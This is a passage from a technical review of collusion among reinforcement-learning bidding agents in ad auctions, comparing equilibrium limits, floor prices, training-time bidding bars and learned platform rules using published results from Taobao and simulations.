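The earlier version shows the effect of tightening the limit in a simulated market. Mou and colleagues express ε and the largest gain available to any one agent as shares of the total value won by all agents:

| Limit (ε) | Total value | Revenue | Largest gain available | Share of runs within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5,487 | 4,629 | 0.133 | 100% |
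| 0.12 | 5,295 | 4,971 | 0.101 | 100% |
| 0.08 | 4,966 | 5,183 | 0.076 | 87% |
| 0.04 | 4,781 | 5,271 | 0.048 | 47% |
| 0 | 4,668 | 5,432 | 0.042 | 0% |

Tightening the limit from its loosest setting to its tightest raised revenue by 17% and lowered total value by 15%. The temperature involves the same tradeoff. Revenue rises because agents that must look after their own advertisers bid against each other again, and total value falls because some impressions go to buyers who value them less. At a limit of 0.08, total value was 5% higher than with separately optimised agents, and revenue was about the same. No run reached an exact equilibrium.

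The earlier version describes 100 agents and the later one 1,000, yet both give the same results for the older methods, to the last digit. So the size of the simulated market is uncertain.

All these limits are looser than they look. With 100 agents, the average agent wins 1% of the total value, so a limit of 0.16 lets an agent give up sixteen times that amount. The system of Wen and colleagues would have met this limit, since its largest available gain was 0.157 on average.

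A limit of this kind also protects small markets poorly. A platform might have 20 separate product categories, each worth 5% of total value, with every impression already going to the agent that values it most. An agent that took over its whole category could then gain at most 5% of the total, so agents in every category could bid next to nothing and still meet a limit of 0.08. A limit set as a share of what each agent could win for itself would fix this.

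Mou and colleagues ran a live test on Taobao with about 1,600 agents over four days, using the loosest limit. Their sales figures show gains of 4.0% over a single-agent method, 2.1% over the system of Wen and colleagues and 6.6% over that of Jin and colleagues. They state the last two gains as 3.5% and 9.1%, which does not match the sales they list. Between 50% and 53% of agents did better than under the comparison method. They did not report the platform's revenue, which was lowest at this limit in the simulation.

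### Low prices that survive

An equilibrium constraint rules out low prices only if some agent could gain by bidding more. When everyone bids a hundredth of their value, almost any losing agent could gain this way. But suppose A bids $10 for an impression and B, which has $8 to spend, bids nothing. A pays nothing and has no reason to change its bid, and B can't afford to outbid A. This is an exact equilibrium under individual rewards, yet the auction earns no revenue.

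*Efficiency of Ad Auctions with Price Displaying* (2022) contains an equilibrium of the same form in a model of ads that show the product's price. Two sellers charge the same price, one bids the maximum and the other bids zero, and the platform earns nothing.

With several ad positions, the auction rules can limit how far prices fall. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (2011) considers a form of GSP in which each advertiser makes a single bid. In every equilibrium that puts the ads in the right order, this auction earns at least half of what a truthful VCG auction would earn from all positions except the first. This guarantee doesn't help in an auction for a single impression, which has only a first position.

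Coordinated bidding can also become stable under individual rewards. In the scheme of Guan, Zhang and colleagues, only the member with the highest value bids, and its bids may grow without limit. If that member values an impression at 0.8 and starts by bidding twice that, a silent member who values it at 0.7 would have to pay 1.6 to win and would lose 0.9. In the simulation with two similar agents, each earned an average profit of 0.110 per auction, enough to cover that loss about once in eight auctions. When the top bid reaches ten times the value, the loss is 7.3, which a member could afford only once in 66 auctions. As bids grow further, a silent member has almost nothing to gain by breaking the rule, and the seller still receives only the outside bid. Mou and colleagues' agents could not follow this scheme exactly, because each sees only its own situation and doesn't know who has the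 highest value.

A stricter definition of equilibrium rules out the case in which B bids nothing. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2017) studies second-price auctions in which each bidder multiplies all its values by one factor between 0 and 1. In a pacing equilibrium, a bidder with money left must use a factor of 1. B wins nothing, so it has money left and must bid its full $8, which A then pays. Requiring each bidder to act in its own interest would not be enough to produce this price, because B does equally well whether it bids $8 or nothing. The rule in Mou and colleagues' later version works similarly.

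Even this stricter rule can leave revenue undetermined. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, three bidders compete for four items:

| Bidder | Budget | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $100 | $1 | $99 | $100 |
| 2 | $1 | $1 | $100 | $99 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

In one equilibrium, bidder 1 bids its full values and bidder 2 bids 1% of its values. Bidder 1 spends its dollar on items 1 and 3, and bidder 2 spends its dollar on item 2. Bidder 1's bid of $100 for item 4 ties with bidder 3's, so bidder 3 gets the item but pays $100. Revenue is $102. In the other equilibrium, the first two bidders swap roles. Bidder 1 bids $1 for item 4, so bidder 3 pays $1 and revenue is $3.

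In both cases, every item goes to a bidder that values it most, and the total value is $399. A platform that chose the equilibrium with the highest total value would therefore have no reason to prefer revenue of $102 to revenue of $3. It could choose by revenue instead, but Conitzer and colleagues proved that finding the pacing equilibrium with the highest revenue is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) extends the study of computational hardness to approximate equilibria.

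Conitzer and colleagues very rarely found more than one equilibrium in randomly generated markets, so gaps this large may be uncommon. However, no agents in those markets were trained to look for the equilibrium that suits them jointly. When budgets bind, agents trained to maximise total value can favour equilibria with low losing bids, because the winners pay less and can spend the savings on other impressions.

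## Setting minimum bids with floors and learned bars

Equilibrium constraints raise prices only where some agent could gain by bidding more, but a minimum bid can raise them even where no agent would gain. The platform can enforce the minimum in the auction itself, as a floor price, or only during training, as a bidding bar.

Suppose again that an impression is worth $10 to A and $8 to B, and that the agents have learned to bid 10 cents and 8 cents. If the platform sets a floor of $6, neither bid wins and the shared reward drops from 10 to zero. A then learns to bid at least $6 while B stays below the floor, so A pays $6. When demand is weak, however, the floor can prevent a sale. If an impression is worth at most $5.50 to anyone, and no agent will pay more than it is worth, the impression goes unsold, although even suppressed bids would have sold it without the floor.

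Budgets complicate the choice of floor. In the two-auction example, where A and B have $8 each, a floor of $4 lets A win both impressions and spend its whole budget, so total value is $20 and revenue is $8. With a floor of $5, A can afford only one impression. The agents then do best if B buys the first and A buys the second, which lowers total value to $18 but raises revenue to $10, whereas revenue never exceeded $8 without a floor.

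### How collusion changes the best floor

When bidders compete, a floor seldom sets the price. If A and B bid $10 and $8, a floor of $6 changes nothing. A floor adds revenue only when it falls between the two highest bids. When a ring includes every bidder, the floor sets the price of every sale. Marshall and Marx note that such a ring sends only its highest-value member to bid, and that member wins at the floor in both first-price and second-price auctions.

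Graham and Marshall proved that the seller's best floor rises with the size of the ring. A higher floor leaves more items unsold, but a seller facing a large ring has less revenue to lose. The table shows average revenue when bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the bidders compete, the best floor is 0.5 however many there are.

| Bidders | Competition, floor of 0.5 | Full ring, floor of 0.5 | Best floor against the ring | Full ring, best floor | Items unsold at that floor |
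|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.469 | 0.669 | 0.535 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.500 | 0.787 | 0.715 | 9% |

Ten bidders in one shared system would pay nothing without a floor, but the right floor recovers most of the lost revenue. That floor can also leave the bidders worse off than if they had never colluded. Graham and Marshall found this for fewer than five bidders with evenly spread values. With two bidders, each earns an average of 0.077 by colluding and 0.083 by competing under the lower floor that the seller would set for competing bidders. Advertisers could likewise lose from using agents that hold prices down if the platform raises its floor in response.

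A floor can also break up a ring of human bidders. *Collusion enforcement in repeated first-price auctions* (Zhang, 2022) models a ring whose members cooperate because cheating would end the collusion for good. The ring works only if members care enough about future profit, which Zhang measures by a discount factor between 0 and 1. For two bidders with evenly spread values, the ring gains nothing if the factor is 0.5 or less. A minimum bid of 0.5 raises that limit to 0.8.

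For slightly more patient members, the seller does best to raise the floor just enough to make collusion pointless, up to about 0.618. Once the discount factor exceeds 0.87, doing this would lose too many sales, so the best floor falls, and it settles at 0.577 once the factor passes 0.94. Agents with a shared reward don't need a threat to keep colluding, so a floor can't stop them. It can only secure the seller a share of the gain from collusion, as it does against the most patient ring.

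Adding an outside bidder may raise revenue more than setting a floor, since Rawat recalls a classic result that one additional bidder raises revenue more than the best floor does. In the example with two colluding bidders, an outside bidder with the same range of values would bring average revenue to 0.417 without any floor, while the best floor alone brings it to 0.385.

A floor is the wrong remedy for agents that bid low only to make a tight budget last. If an agent has $20 and buys twenty impressions at $1 each, a floor of $2 halves the number it can buy and leaves the platform's income at $20.

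### Floors based on past prices

A single floor for all impressions is too high for some and too low for others. In PlatformBid, Yang and colleagues gave each impression its own floor, equal to 80% of the lowest winning cost in the original auction log. If that cost was $5, the floor is $4, and the simulator withholds the impression when the highest bid is below $4.

The description does not say whether the winner must also pay at least the floor, as auctions usually require. If the winner pays only the second-highest bid, agents can easily get around the rule. A can bid $10 while B bids 10 cents, and the impression sells for 10 cents.

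Yang and colleagues tested higher floors on the data in which conversions were rare. The table gives the average advertiser score, which counts conversions and is reduced when they cost more than the advertiser's target. All 48 advertisers used the same method, and in the promotional setting seven had doubled budgets.

| Setting | Method | Floor 80% | Floor 85% | Floor 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
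| Ordinary budgets | Decision Transformer variant | 26.62 | 25.75 | 25.33 |
| Ordinary budgets | BidFlow | 30.59 | 28.57 | 26.23 |
| Promotional budgets | Decision Transformer variant | 29.17 | 26.13 | 24.39 |
| Promotional budgets | BidFlow | 32.41 | 30.78 | 28.88 |

Each increase in the floor lowered the scores, which is expected whenever a floor is high enough to block some bids, with or without collusion. The effect of the 80% rule on revenue is unknown without revenue figures for the higher floors or a run with no floor. The learning methods trained on old bidding records, so the floor could block low bids, but agents couldn't learn from it to bid higher.

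A seller can also set a different floor for each bidder. Nedelec and colleagues describe two versions of the second-price auction with such floors. Suppose A bids $10 and has a floor of $12, while B bids $8 and has a floor of $6. In a "lazy" auction, only the highest bidder can win. A bid below its floor, so the impression goes unsold. In an "eager" auction, the seller first removes every bidder that bid below its floor, so B wins and pays $6. The best floors are easier to calculate for lazy auctions.

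If the seller computes a bidder's floor from that bidder's past bids, the bidder has a reason to influence it. *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (2018) describes a simple strategy in which the bidder bids above its value when its value is low. For example, a single bidder has values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it bids honestly, the seller's best floor is 0.5. If it instead bids 0.25 / (1 − v) whenever its value v is below 0.5, every floor between 0.25 and 0.5 earns the seller the same 0.25 on average, so the seller has no reason to choose a floor above 0.25. At that floor, the bidder's average payment is still 0.25, but its average profit doubles from 0.125 to 0.25. When all bidders use strategies of this kind, they can recover everything the floors had cost them.

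A floor based on recent prices can also drift downwards without any such strategy, just as a revenue benchmark can. If agents always pay the floor and each new floor is 80% of recent prices, the third floor is 51% of the original price. This can't happen in PlatformBid because the log is fixed.

Floors also work less well when bidders can do without the item. That may help explain why a higher floor failed in Zhao and Berman's simulated marketplace. The merchants' products still appeared in the unpaid results below the ad, so merchants who didn't win the ad lost only part of their sales.

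### Bars that exist only during training

Wen and colleagues wanted to raise bids without changing the auction. The simplest version of their idea is a fixed bar. An agent that bids below it during training receives no reward, whatever happens in the auction. A fixed bar needs careful tuning, however, and one level doesn't suit agents with different budgets and values. Their full system therefore gives each bidding agent a bar agent, a second learner that chooses the bar. For every auction in training:

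1. The bidding agent and its bar agent see the same information.
2. The bidding agent chooses a bid, and the bar agent chooses a bar on the same scale from 0 to 5.
3. The auction receives only the bids. It determines the winner and the payment as usual.
4. The system divides the total value among the bidding agents according to their bids, using the temperature-based split.
5. If an agent's bid is at least as high as its bar, the agent keeps its share and its bar agent receives the auction payment as a reward. Otherwise both receive nothing.

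A bar can influence losing agents because the split gives them a share of the reward that they could forfeit. With an individual reward, an agent that expected to lose would get nothing anyway, so a bar would give it no incentive to raise the losing bid that sets the price.

Suppose A bids 3 for an impression worth 10 to it, and B bids 2. The price is 2, and at a temperature of 4, B's share of the reward is 4.38. The table shows the effects of different bars for B.

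| B's bar | B's reward | Bar agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.38 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.38 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.38 | 2 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

The bar agent gets no reward if its bar is above the bid. A bar well below the bid doesn't reduce the agent's reward at first, but it lets B bid less. If B drops its bid to 1 to save the team's budget, the price and the bar agent's reward fall to 1. With a bar of 2, B would receive nothing for bidding 1 and would learn to bid 2 again.

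The bar can also push bids up. If B's bar is usually 2 but is 2.5 in one auction out of ten, B averages 3.94 by bidding 2 and 4.69 by bidding 2.5. B therefore learns to bid above its usual bar, and the bar can then rise with B's bids. Without the condition in step 5, a bar agent rewarded for high prices would have no incentive to stop raising the bar, and Wen and colleagues expected that to produce extremely high bars and lower welfare.

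This explanation depends on how the agents learn together, because a high bar doesn't increase the bar agent's reward in any single auction. In the table, bars of 0 and 2 earn the same, and if B sometimes bid 1.5, a bar of 0 would earn more. The bars also don't affect budgets or later auctions that day, so a bar agent that treated the bids as fixed would have no reason to set a bar above zero.

In practice the bars did follow the bids. Wen and colleagues plotted one simulated day with two agents, and each bar stayed just below its agent's bid, peaking and dipping at similar times. One possible reason is that the agents learned from a store of the latest 5,000 episodes. If bids and bars had risen together, high bars would have coincided with high payments in the stored data. To speed up the bar networks' learning, Wen and colleagues trained them twice as often as the bidding networks. They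 also wrote that the reward scheme needed further work.

### Results with fixed and learned bars

Wen and colleagues tested the bars on their replay of Alibaba's search auctions, with unequal budgets twice as large as in the main test. They removed the bars before measuring the results, so any effect had to come from what the bidding agents had learned. Standard deviations are in brackets:

| Version | Revenue | Welfare |
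|---|---|---|
| No bars | 99.6 (18.2) | 104.0 (3.3) |
| Fixed bar of 1 | 114.3 (17.1) | 104.5 (1.4) |
| Fixed bar of 4 | 164.9 (1.3) | 99.3 (0.4) |
| Learned bars | 134.6 (8.2) | 103.9 (1.2) |

Learned bars raised revenue by 35%, an increase almost twice the larger of the two standard deviations, and left welfare about the same. A fixed bar of 4 raised revenue by 66% but lowered welfare by about 5%. It also nearly eliminated the variation in revenue, which fits the explanation that the price had varied because the reward did not determine it.

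The advantage of learning the bars is less certain. Wen and colleagues did not try a fixed bar of 2 or 3. If welfare under fixed bars fell linearly as revenue rose, a fixed bar that earned 134.6 would give welfare of about 102.4. Learned bars gave welfare 1.5 points higher, a gap only slightly larger than their standard deviation. A platform could perhaps get most of the benefit by trying a few fixed bars.

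In the main test, the full system combined learned bars with the split at a temperature of 4:

| Reward | Revenue, equal budgets | Welfare, equal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets | Welfare, unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 86.8 | 104.1 | 85.0 | 99.6 |
| Fully shared | 66.9 | 104.3 | 52.9 | 103.0 |
| Full system | 80.6 | 105.3 | 69.0 | 103.4 |

The full system recovered about two thirds of the lost revenue with equal budgets and half with unequal ones. With the same unequal budgets, the split alone had earned more (74.8) at a temperature of 2, though with lower welfare and after a shorter training run. Lowering the temperature may therefore protect revenue as effectively as adding bars. Wen and colleagues did not test bars with a fully shared reward, so it is unclear whether bars alone could protect revenue.

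They then ran the full system on 1% of the traffic of Taobao's display-ad platform for five days, from 30 January to 3 February 2021. The comparison was with agents trained on individual rewards:

| Measure | Individual rewards | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Purchases | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Additions to carts | 20.4 | 21.4 |
| Social welfare | 100.0 | 104.6 |
| Revenue | 100.0 | 96.1 |

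All three groups of advertisers gained between 4% and 5%, while the platform lost 3.9% of its revenue. Advertisers paid about 8% less per unit of value. The system had kept prices from collapsing but had not restored them to the competitive level. Wen and colleagues gave no daily figures or standard deviations, so a 4% difference over five days could be partly due to chance.

### Where bars can fail

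In a single-item auction, the second-highest bid sets the price, but every bar agent whose bidder clears its bar receives the same payment. Suppose three agents bid 4, 2 and 1, and all clear their bars. Raising the second bid by 0.5 raises the price by 0.5, but raising either of the others by 0.5 doesn't change it. All three bar agents still receive the same payment, so it is a weak signal of how each one affected the price. The signal gets weaker as the number of agents grows, and it disappears when the price is zero, because every bar agent then earns nothing. Bars may therefore be better at preventing a collapse in prices than at reversing one.

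A bar restrains agents only during training, so an auction without a floor will accept a 10-cent bid from an agent trained with a $6 bar. If the platform freezes the policies, their bids can still become too low when demand changes. If it keeps training them on live auctions without bars, the agents again have a reason to save money by bidding less. The Taobao test could not show how long the effect lasts, because Wen and colleagues updated the networks every two hours.

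Yang and colleagues call their floor analogous to Wen and colleagues' fixed bar, but the two have different weaknesses. A floor keeps working after training, but agents can learn where it is and settle there. A bar doesn't change the auction, so it can't cause an impression to go unsold, but it works only if agents keep bidding as they did in training. A platform could use both, with a low floor as a safeguard in case the learned bids fall.

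### Rules that the platform learns

A higher bar helps only after the bidding agents have adjusted to it, so it makes sense to delay the bar agent's reward until then. Brero, Mibuari and colleagues, in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022), used this kind of delay against collusion between sellers. They simulated a marketplace where two Q-learning agents set prices for competing products, each to maximise its own profit. The platform chose a price threshold and hid any seller that charged more, much as an auctioneer rejects bids below a floor.

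The platform learned its rule by reinforcement learning in two phases. In the first, the sellers adapted to the current rule for 50,000 steps while the platform received no reward. In the second, the sellers stopped learning, and for 30 steps the platform's reward was consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get from their purchases minus what they pay.

Both sellers ended up charging the lowest profitable price, and consumer surplus came close to its maximum. The learned rules outperformed two hand-made ones, including one that shows buyers only the cheapest seller. When the platform instead learned at the same time as the sellers and received a reward at every step, it could not beat the better of the two hand-made rules.

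Wen and colleagues' bar agents learn at the same time as the bidding agents. They might do better if the platform held the bars fixed while the bidding agents trained, then rewarded the bar agents with the resulting revenue. But this would take many more training steps. Brero and colleagues trained for 50 million steps, enough for about 1,000 rounds of adaptation. A single training run of Wen and colleagues' bidding agents took 3.5 million steps, so 1,000 runs would take 3.5 billion.

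The learned rules were also fragile when sellers' costs rose. Brero and colleagues trained them with a production cost of 1 for each seller, then raised the cost to 1.38 or 1.67. A threshold just above the old cost can then hide every seller, much as a floor can leave impressions unsold. To address this, the researchers replaced the sellers' prices with random ones in 40% of the reward steps and let the threshold depend on the prices currently on offer. This rule worked much better at the higher costs and still limited collusion at the original cost. A single fixed threshold performed very poorly at the new costs, even with the random prices.

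Those sellers each worked for themselves, so a good rule could make them compete again. For bidders with a shared reward, a learned floor would still be a take-it-or-leave-it price. The platform might set it at a better level, but the agents would have no reason to outbid each other above it.

Randomness in the auction could give some bidders a reason not to bid low. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) shows that when bidders' values stay the same over many auctions, randomised auctions can bring them to truthful bidding faster than deterministic ones. In an ordinary second-price auction, B earns nothing from any bid below A's, so it has little chance to learn which of those bids is best. Suppose that in one auction out of twenty, the platform leaves A out and offers the impression to B alone at a random price between $0 and $10, and B buys it if its bid is at least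 that high. If B bids low, it now misses impressions it would like.

This would also affect agents whose shared reward counts only value. If B bids 8 cents, it nearly always misses the special offer, and each miss loses the team $8 of value. If B bids $8, it accepts four offers out of five, which adds about 32 cents per auction to the average shared reward. A still wins all the ordinary auctions but now pays $8 for each. To get this higher price, the platform accepts that up to 5% of impressions go unsold or go to B, who values them less. The method fails if the shared reward also subtracts payments, because B's higher bid would then cost the team $7.92 in every ordinary auction and gain it only about 16 cents per auction from the special offers.
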